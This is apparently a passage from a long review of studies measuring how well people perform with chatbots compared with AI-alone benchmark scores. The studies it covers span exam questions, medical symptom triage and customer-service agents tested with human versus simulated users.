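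Adding people's unaided scores to the AI-alone scores improved the prediction. The combined formula reached a correlation of 0.63 in the direct condition and 0.55 in the answer-first condition.

### Lost answers and corrected errors

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations, so the following figures depend on an AI judge. Only 34% of the conversations resembled the benchmark, in that the person restated the question almost exactly, the chatbot answered it, and the person submitted that answer.

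One cause of wrong answers is that people leave out part of the question. The paper prints this question from the study:

- A bag has 4 red and 6 blue marbles. Someone draws one, doesn't put it back, and draws another. What is the probability that both are the same colour?

In a constructed example, an exam question asks for the chance of drawing two marbles of the same colour from four of one colour and six of another, without putting the first marble back. The options are 1/8, 8/15, 1/15 and 7/15. A participant gives the chatbot the numbers of marbles but forgets to mention that the first one stays out. The chatbot calculates as if it goes back in and gets (4/10)² + (6/10)², or 52%. The participant picks the nearest option, 8/15, which is about 53%, but the right answer is (4 × 3 + 6 × 5) / (10 × 9), or 7/15. The chatbot's arithmetic was correct for the question it received, and it might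 have solved the full question every time.

Chang and colleagues looked at participants' wrong answers to questions that the chatbot alone had answered correctly all 50 times. In the more than 300 such cases with GPT-4o, it had given the participant the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. Most of these errors therefore arose before the participant had a correct answer to accept or reject. In 69% of the cases, the participant's first real message was not a near-exact restatement of the question.

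People also catch chatbots' mistakes. Another question in the study asks which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 could not have been rounded to the nearest hundred to give 500. In a second constructed example, the chatbot rounds to the nearest ten by mistake and picks 547 because it "rounds to 550". A participant who remembers that everything from 450 to 549 rounds to 500 can reject this and choose 559. Corrections like this were more common with Llama, which made more mistakes. These corrections and the answers people already knew help explain why Llama's users came so close to GPT-4o's.

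Participants sometimes reached the correct answer on questions that the chatbot alone got right less than 10% of the time. The chatbot supplied the answer in 49% of these cases with GPT-4o and 43% with Llama, perhaps because the participant had phrased the question more helpfully. Luck accounts for some of the other correct answers, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

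Overall, the chatbot helped much more than it hurt. In the answer-first condition, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the chatbot and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

### A simulated user trained on the conversations

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to simulate a participant, using real users' conversations about 237 of the questions. The simulated user reads the exam question and writes an opening message. After each reply, it either writes another message or submits an answer. The researchers ran ten simulated conversations for each of the remaining questions and compared the results with real users' scores.

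The table gives the correlation with those scores across questions and the average error in percentage points. IQA-EVAL is an earlier simulated user that uses only written instructions.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Error, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, letter-only | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
| AI alone, free text | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| IQA-EVAL | 0.50 | 18 | 0.43 | 22 |
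| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Before training, the simulated user made too few of the mistakes people make and predicted perfect scores for far too many questions. Training raised its correlation with real users' results by 22 points for GPT-4o and 26 for Llama. Its lead over the free-text test, which needs no simulated user, was smaller, at 14 points for GPT-4o and only 4 for Llama. The untrained versions predicted results with Llama less well than the free-text test did, so adding a simulated user doesn't automatically make a benchmark more realistic.

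Even the trained version was off by 15 to 17 points on an average question. Some of that error is noise in the human scores. For a question that people get right 70% of the time, a score based on eight answers will be off by about 13 points on average, so a perfect simulated user would also appear to be wrong. It is harder to tell whether the training carries over, because the test used new questions but the same subjects, kind of participant and two chatbots as in training.

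Later work on simulated users has mostly had other goals. *SimulatorArena* (2025) checked simulated users against 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. The best ones, which followed profiles of individual users, reached a correlation of over 0.7 with people's ratings. *TRACER* (2026) trained a simulated user, and annotators who saw one real and one simulated conversation picked out the human in 49.5% of cases, which is no better than guessing. A simulated user could pass this test and still answer more or fewer exam questions correctly than real people do.

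### Evidence from newer models

Researchers do not appear to have repeated ChatBench's full comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, report a similar narrowing, with GPT-4o adding 29 points to people's performance and Llama-3.1-8b adding 23. But they used the same two models as ChatBench and describe their material as "human–AI benchmark data" from 667 people, so this may be a new analysis of ChatBench rather than independent support. They also found that people who were better at working out what others know got better results with a chatbot, but not when they worked alone. That fits the marble example, where the participant had to notice what the chatbot hadn't been told.

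*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) used ChatBench as a benchmark, again with versions of GPT-4o and Llama. It skipped a user study for goal-oriented tasks on the grounds that simulated benchmarks had already been shown to match real interactions. ChatBench's correlations of 0.63 and 0.65 are too low to support such a confident claim.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an update. The study gave beginners access to several 2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. On LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, the best model alone scored 60.5% and the assisted beginners scored 42.2%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, the best model alone scored 21.1% and the assisted beginners scored 27.8%. Only ten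 people worked on the written questions, and a few found some of the exam questions posted online, so the beginners' higher score on Humanity's Last Exam is weak evidence that people improve on strong models.

People's ability to catch errors probably matters less as models improve, because the remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. On questions where the model was least confident, they showed participants its two most likely answers with explanations. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about level with the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right, but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not statistically significant. Participants couldn't ask the model anything, so the experiment provides little evidence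 about omitted details. They also had no special training, and experts might catch more errors.

Older evidence is consistent with this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed best alone, the people or the AI.

A repetition of ChatBench would also need harder questions. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a selection of MMLU questions, and the scores ranged from about 92% to 96%. People can improve very little on scores that high, so most of any difference between AI-alone and user-with-AI scores would have to come from questions that the AI answers correctly alone but users working with it get wrong.

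Wang and colleagues also sent identical prompts, without users, through the companies' chat websites and through the API, the direct connection for software that most benchmarks use. Across nine benchmarks, accuracy was 3.4 points lower on the websites, although the researchers couldn't confirm that both used the same model version. On MMLU, the systems' rankings on the websites and through the API were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.11. Researchers who compare a published benchmark score with the results of people using a chat website may therefore blame people for a difference between the website and the API, unless they also test the website without users.

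### Exam questions and real needs

ChatBench's participants were role-playing in the sense that the researchers supplied the questions. They had little reason to care about an answer beyond a 10-cent bonus, and they answered 13 questions in a row, including one that checked whether they were paying attention. Some may have put less effort into their messages than people who need an answer. Accuracy was only about 3 points higher in a pilot with the bonus than in one without it.

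The exam format also made the task easier in some ways. Every participant could see a complete, carefully worded question and four options, one of which was right. In the marble example, the participant could have realized that something was wrong because 52% was not among the options. A person asking a chatbot about medical symptoms has no list of options and may not know which details to include.

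Practical work involves steps beyond answering questions. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomized trial in a physical laboratory, strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help beginners with laboratory work. Participants who used the models more did not perform better. The 10-point error in ChatBench's free-text score was measured for two 2024 chatbots on questions with answer keys, so it could be larger or smaller for an agent that carries out a task.

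## Members of the public using chatbots to judge medical symptoms

A person who asks a chatbot about symptoms has to decide which ones to mention and how to interpret the reply. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people in the United Kingdom do this with three chatbots. When the chatbots received the whole medical case, they almost always named a relevant condition. People using the chatbots named one in about a third of cases at best, less often than people who looked for information in their usual way.

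### The trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. In the haemorrhage scenario, the participant plays a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema on a Friday night. Every scenario also describes the patient's daily life and medical history, much of which is irrelevant, so participants had to work out what mattered.

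The researchers recruited 1,298 adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use any source they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The trial therefore compares chatbots with ordinary internet use, not with no help. Participants did up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 answers per group.

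Participants answered two questions about each scenario. For one, they chose which of five levels of care the patient needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner (GP), urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. The right answer was the one all three doctors had agreed on. For the other, they named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to their choice. Four more doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions for each scenario. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from any of the four lists.

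A program scored the answers by comparing the spelling of the conditions, allowing for small differences. It could have rejected correct answers written in everyday language, but this seems to have been rare. Of 200 answers that the researchers also scored by hand, the program wrongly rejected two and wrongly accepted two.

### Results for conditions and level of care

The researchers also gave each chatbot the full text of every scenario 60 times, without a user, and asked it the same questions. On average, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. Each of the three groups of people using the chatbots named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in under 44.2%.

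The control group was more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition. Its odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times theirs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.45 to 2.13. If chatbot users succeeded at most 34.5% of the time, then at that ratio the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. The control group was also better at naming the serious conditions that doctors call red flags.

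None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often they chose the right level of care. Participants overall were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is 5 to 6 percentage points, so the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

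In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off not using chatbots". The trial supports this for naming conditions but not for choosing a level of care. The second result is arguably more important, since a patient with a brain haemorrhage needs to call an ambulance whether or not they can name the problem.

### Where the right answers went missing

The table shows how often each chatbot named a relevant condition when it had the full scenario and when it had only what participants told it. The last column gives each chatbot's score for level of care with the full scenario. All figures are percentages.

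| Chatbot | Relevant condition, full scenario | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right level of care, full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so part of the loss came from conversations in which participants never received a correct suggestion. To find the cause, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. The sample is small (the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 30 is about 36% to 70%), but participants in ChatBench also left out details.

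Two participants with the headache scenario sent very similar messages, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Lumley (2026) notes in *Medical chatbots* that the first participant had emphasised how suddenly the headache started, while the second hadn't mentioned it. Sudden onset is a warning sign of a haemorrhage. Patients may leave out a detail that a doctor would ask about immediately because it seems too minor to type.

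The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, a chatbot gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In one conversation, a chatbot recommended both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

The other part of the loss came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. This happened in about 69% of conversations, but under 34.5% of final answers were correct, so participants adopted the correct suggestion at most about half the time. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Participants' choices among the suggestions were therefore only slightly better than picking at random. They may have read the replies carefully and still had no way to tell which suggestion was right,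 and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A different chatbot came first on each measure. Llama 3 was best at naming conditions when given the full scenario, Command R+ mentioned them most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users named relevant conditions most often in their final answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Even so, a developer choosing by the AI-alone score for conditions would have picked Llama 3, and the results don't suggest that its users did better than GPT-4o's.

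### Advice based on the complete case

An earlier experiment removed the problem of incomplete descriptions. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 600 people in Germany in March 2024 and showed each person one of 27 symptom descriptions written by real patients who were deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the symptoms themselves. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had obtained the advice beforehand by entering the cases themselves, so participants did not have to describe the symptoms.

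ChatGPT's advice made no difference. Participants chose correctly 54.8% of the time before reading it and 54.2% after. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) in earlier testing, so its advice closed about two thirds of the gap between participants' accuracy and the app's.

The result for Ada is evidence that people can benefit from a machine's medical advice. The result for ChatGPT may mean that readers failed to use good advice, or that the advice was no better than their own judgement. Interviews with 24 other people offer some support for the first explanation, as some complained of generic replies or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. An app that gives a short, specific recommendation may be easier to follow than a chatbot that covers every possibility.

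### Whether the comparison is fair

The contrast between 94.9% and 34.5% may exaggerate how much accuracy is lost when people use the chatbots, because an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. Bean and colleagues report that participants named 1.33 conditions on average. The article's main text doesn't give this average for the chatbots alone, but they probably named more, since they were asked for all relevant conditions.

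List length can have a large effect. Suppose each condition on a list has the same chance *p* of being relevant, independently of the others. The chance that a list of *k* conditions contains at least one relevant one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.34, the share of the chatbots' suggestions in conversation that were relevant, the formula gives:

| Conditions on the list | Chance that at least one is relevant |
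|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 7 | 95% |

A list of one condition does about as well as the participants did, and a list of seven does about as well as the chatbots did alone. List length probably explains only part of this difference, though it could in theory explain all of it. The conditions on a list aren't independent, since a chatbot that misreads a case is likely to get several wrong together. A chatbot with the full scenario should also be right more often per condition than one with a vague description. Scoring only the first condition in every answer would show how much of the difference remains.

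The question about level of care avoids this problem because it allows only one answer. The chatbots alone averaged 56.3% and their users scored below 44.2%, a gap of at least 12 points. For GPT-4o the gap was at least 20 points, while for Llama 3 the difference was not statistically significant. The average gap is closer to the 10-point error in ChatBench's free-text scores than to the 60-point gap for conditions. The chatbots' own knowledge was also a limit, since a participant who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would still have chosen the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time.

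The AI-alone score is best read as an estimate of what the chatbot knows, since real patients don't have a case written by doctors to give it. Bean and colleagues added the AI-alone tests after preregistering the trial, to explain its results. The comparison between chatbot users and the control group was preregistered, so it is the stronger evidence.

Participants were role-playing, which could bias the results in either direction. They had a written list of symptoms, which real patients don't. But they felt no pain or worry, had little reason to keep asking, and couldn't answer a chatbot's question about anything the scenario left out. A real patient with a terrifying headache would probably mention that it came on suddenly. The control group acted out the same scenarios and still did better at identifying conditions, so role-playing could explain part of that difference only if it hindered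 chatbot users more than people searching the web.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues checked whether two kinds of automated test could have predicted participants' results. The first used MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions. The researchers selected 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios and compared each chatbot's score on them with its users' results for the same scenario. The chatbots' exam scores were higher than their users' scores in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a level of care. In several cases a chatbot scored over 80% while its users scored under 20%. Exam scores and users' results were largely uncorrelated.

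This was a rough test of whether exams can predict users' results. Tinnitus had only six matching questions, so a single answer changed the score by 17 percentage points, and noise that large weakens any correlation. A question that mentions pneumonia may ask how to treat it rather than how to recognise it. Better-matched questions might have predicted users' results somewhat better, but they still wouldn't have measured whether a patient mentions the right symptoms.

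The second test replaced the participants with simulated users. GPT-4o received a scenario and instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language and keep its messages short. It then talked to one of the three chatbots and answered the two questions. The researchers ran ten conversations for each combination of chatbot and scenario, 300 in all.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Their score for conditions fell between the AI-alone score and the participants' results, but closer to the participants' results. Their score for level of care was no closer to the participants' results than the AI-alone score of 56.3% was. The simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

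To test whether the simulated patients at least did worse on the same scenarios as people, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results for the ten scenarios. The line's slope (the regression coefficient) is 1 if human accuracy rises by one point for each point of simulated accuracy, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table gives the slopes with their margins of error.

| Chatbot | Level of care | Relevant condition |
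|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The simulated patients' results did not predict how well people identified conditions. For level of care, they were more predictive than the slopes suggest. Simulated results were nearly always 0% or 100%, so a slope of 1 would have required people to be unanimous too. A slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 points better in scenarios where the simulated patients always succeeded than in those where they always failed. A difference of that size would help identify difficult scenarios, but the margin of error allows anything from 8 to 58 points.

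Bean and colleagues conclude that safety tests need real people. Their results justify this for the simulated patient they used, a 2024 model working from written instructions. But they didn't test a simulated user trained on real conversations, like the one Chang and colleagues built, and such a simulator might predict patients' mistakes better.

### Chatbots that lead the interview

Lumley argues that doctors, like lawyers and plumbers, have to learn what to ask people who aren't specialists, and that nothing in principle prevents chatbots from learning it too. It may therefore be fair to fault a chatbot for missing a symptom that the user didn't mention. Later studies suggest that asking such questions reduces the loss from incomplete descriptions. They provide little evidence on whether people have become better at choosing among a chatbot's suggestions, so it is unclear how much of the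 overall gap remains.

The largest of these studies, Google's *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), offered a symptom-checking agent to Fitbit app users in the United States from June 2025 to April 2026. The 13,917 participants described their own symptoms rather than role-playing. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five versions of the agent. One behaved like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, using either the standard questions that medical students learn or questions they chose themselves.

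A list counted as correct if one of its top five entries matched the diagnosis the participant later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The interviewing versions were on average about 28% more accurate than the ordinary chatbot. The versions using standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the agent did, though they might have done better if they could have asked their own questions.

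This is good evidence that interviewing helps, but the accuracy figures are less certain. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants reported a diagnosis, and people who obtain one may have clearer symptoms than people who don't. Some already had their diagnosis when they started the conversation, which may have influenced how they described their symptoms. Breda and colleagues also cite the fall from 94.9% to 34.5% in the earlier trial as a reason for testing with real users. Their figures don't show that this gap has closed, because they scored the agent's list of five conditions, whereas the 34.5% refers to the one or two that people named themselves. The study also had no group without AI and didn't score what participants decided to do.

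*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) was a smaller study that tested a newer model with patients at a clinic in Boston. In it, 100 adults talked to AMIE, an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asks questions, summarises the patient's answers and invites corrections before it offers possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after the appointment, the researchers looked up the final diagnosis in each patient's medical record. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%.

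Those results are encouraging, especially as matching a single final diagnosis is harder than naming any condition on four doctors' combined lists. But the patients were a selected group, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded mental health problems and people who couldn't use a computer. A doctor watched every conversation and corrected errors afterwards, and all the patients then saw a clinician as planned. They never had to choose a level of care based on AMIE's advice, and the study had no control group to show what they would have understood without it.

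In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), participants brought their own health questions to two chatbots. They found the one that asked for more context more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. *SymptomAI* included a variant of the question-asking chatbot among its interviewing versions, so there is evidence that the approach improves both ratings and accuracy.

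*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a basic chatbot with two specialised agents for people preparing for a doctor's appointment. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask than those who used the basic chatbot. Independent clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and all three systems as similarly high on safety. A comparison between chatbots can help a company choose a design, but it can't show whether people would prepare as well with a search engine and a notepad.

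### Newer models and the level of care

A chatbot that asks good questions can still recommend the wrong level of care. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that language models chose the right level of care 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, and laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%. The ranges overlap, so even someone who followed a model's advice exactly might gain little.

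*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 models on 45 cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement with newer models. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, was the most accurate at 74%. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were better at recognising cases that people could treat themselves. The study predates OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which may do better.

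A GP who worked on the 2024 trial writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer chatbots point to the same problems in triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care. The article doesn't name the studies. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home.

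The figure for emergencies rests on only four cases, which involved asthma attacks and a dangerous complication of diabetes. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) traces it to 33 failures in 64 responses to variants of those cases. Sixteen variants of one case are much weaker evidence than 16 different cases. The paper also argues that the format contributed to the failures, because the original test's instructions barred the model from asking clarifying questions and required a fixed form of answer. ChatBench's letter-only format had a similar effect on mathematics scores. Allowing questions and free text would make the test more like a real conversation, but it would still not include patients, who might leave out the symptom that matters or misread the advice during an asthma attack.

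## Customer-service agents tested with people in place of simulated customers

Unlike a chatbot that gives medical advice, which leaves the patient to act, a customer-service agent can change an order or cancel a flight itself. An evaluator can then compare the company's records with the result the customer wanted. τ-bench, the benchmark with Mei Davis's order, does this after conversations with simulated customers. Two research teams replaced the simulated customers with people. The agent mostly did worse with people, but faulty tasks, role-playing and chance all affect the two studies' results.

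### A task from the benchmark

In one retail task, a customer wants to exchange the keyboard in an order for a similar one with clicky switches, and the thermostat in the same order for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky, full-size keyboard with a coloured backlight, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. Only the simulated customer sees these instructions.

The agent has the shop's written rules and tools, which are commands for looking up customers, orders and products and for changing orders. It has to find out from the conversation what the customer wants, search the stock, and make the exchange if the rules allow it. The rule-based check accepts only one final state of the database.

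The result also depends on the customer. A customer who forgets to mention the backlight may get a keyboard that fails the check, even though the agent did exactly what the customer asked. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, in which customers book, change and cancel flights.

### Success rates with people and with simulated customers

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific to play the customers. Three participants attempted each of the 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations with one agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks with the same agent. Four of these models had been trained specifically to imitate users or to sound human.

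The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8% of the time. The margin of error on the human figure is about 4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 14-point gap. But 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and the typical gap was smaller.

The agent did worse with the four specialised models as customers than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. That is plausible, since one of the models sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer-service agent.

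The same doubt applies to the participants, who were also following a script. A participant can misread the instructions and ask for the wrong thing, whereas real customers know what they want even if they explain it badly. Such misreadings probably caused some of the failures with people, so the agent might score higher than 63.6% with real customers.

The researchers tried to limit the problem by having GPT-5 review every conversation and discarding those in which the participant had played the role badly or answered the survey carelessly. On 51 conversations that a researcher had also graded, GPT-5 caught 9 of the 11 bad ones and wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. The filter must have removed many misreadings, but it may also have removed some ordinary human confusion, which a real agent has to deal with.

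### How the simulated customers behaved

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and the participant typed only those. The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same name and ZIP code in a full, friendly sentence and finished in three turns. It also confirmed the return, the order number and the refund method in a single message.

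The table compares GPT-4o's messages with people's across the whole benchmark. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of customer turns that show each behaviour.

| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0 | 1.0 | 7 |
| Polite wording, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3 | 49.0 | 48 |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" | 7.3 | 14.6 | 67 |
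| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4 | 19.1 | 61 |

The similarity score is the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 to 100:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller rate) / (the sum of both rates)

For politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The score depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a small difference in a rare behaviour can lower the score more than a large difference in a common one. UserLM-8B, one of the specialised models, expressed certainty in 10.6% of turns, against 1.0% for people. That gap of under 10 points gives a score of 17, lower than the 48 for GPT-4o's 34-point gap on politeness.

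Programs counted these behaviours by matching words and patterns. This works well for message length but less well for frustration, because a customer who writes "instead" may just be choosing another colour. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether apparent reactions to errors followed actual errors.

The overall index combined the behaviour scores with measures of how well each model predicted success rates and survey answers. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, came closest to people, with 76.0 out of 100. When one group of human participants was compared with the others, it scored 92.7. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, well below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1. Developers train models to be helpful and articulate, which makes it harder for them to play an impatient shopper.

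Asking the model to behave more realistically didn't solve the problem. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

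Simulated customers were also poor substitutes for people in the survey after the conversation. On a three-step scale for whether the agent seemed human, GPT-5.1 rated it an average of 1.11 steps higher than participants did. GPT-5.1 also gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success.

### Whether the check or the customer was right

Participants disagreed with 70.6% of the failures the check recorded (about 127 of 180) and 33% of the passes (about 104 of 315). They were therefore no more likely to report success after a pass than after a failure. Their ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same for passes and failures.

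Some of the disputed passes may come from the survey's wording. Participants could answer that the agent had clearly explained a policy that kept it from completing the task. In 81% of these cases, the conversation passed the check. If the policy did forbid the request, the agent was right not to complete the task.

In some of the disputed failures, participants may have missed a wrong database entry. Zhou and colleagues' interface showed them some of the agent's tool calls, which a real customer wouldn't see, so an attentive participant could have caught some of these errors. But nobody showed participants the correct final state.

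The answer key could also be wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) audited every airline and retail task for Amazon. In one retail task, the expected solution exchanged an item for the identical item, which the shop's rules forbid. In an airline task, the key required a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the rules allow this only after a change or cancellation and the customer wanted neither. An agent could pass that task only by breaking the rules.

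Cuadron and colleagues estimate that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks. They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions left out necessary details. In one task, the customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the check accepts only one. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks lists known faults in 24 of the 50.

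Those limits imply that wrong answer keys would make even a perfect agent fail roughly 15 airline tasks and 9 retail tasks, or about 72 conversations at three per task. Even if participants judged all of those conversations successful, at least 55 of the 127 disputed failures would need another explanation. Some could be due to vague instructions, and others to agent errors that participants didn't notice.

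Participants' own mistakes are another likely cause. In the second study with people, the researchers read 45 failed conversations and blamed the participant alone in 62% of them and the agent alone in about 24%. If a participant asks for the wrong item and gets it, the check correctly records a failure because the result doesn't match the script, but the participant can also be right to call the service a success. Zhou and colleagues did not report an audit of their disputed conversations by cause, so the most common cause is unknown.

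Faulty tasks can also change which agent looks best. On the original airline tasks, GPT-5 scored 45.3%, behind Claude Sonnet 4 with 51.3% and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 49.3%. On Cuadron and colleagues' corrected version, GPT-5 came first with 78.9%, against 72.1% for Claude and 58.5% for Qwen3. The original differences were small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between GPT-5's gain of 34 points and Qwen3's gain of 9 was too large for that. However, the corrections also gave the simulated customers fuller instructions, which made them less like real customers, who are often vague.

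Sierra, the company where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, has since adopted many of these corrections in a new version, τ³-Bench. To measure what a database comparison leaves out, *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) separately audits what the agent did and what it told the customer about the rules. None of these repairs needed participants, since an expert can find a wrong answer key by checking it against the rules. The faults also don't explain why the agent did better with simulated customers than with people, because both groups had the same tasks.

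### Customers with different dialects

The second study, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), tested whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each received four tasks from a set of 18 retail tasks. They were divided into nine groups by age, dialect and country, most with about 40 people. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older model than the one Zhou and colleagues' agent used.

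Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested how much the choice of simulated customer affects the agent's score. They ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This 9-point difference is the largest among the six pairs of customer models, and with only three runs per model, its 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 17 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the tasks in its training data. Even so, a developer who compares two published scores should check that both used the same simulated customer.

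The table gives the agent's success rate (in percent) with each group of participants and the calibration error, which measures how far off simulated customers were in predicting that rate.

| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18 to 34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
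| Kenya, aged 18 to 34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
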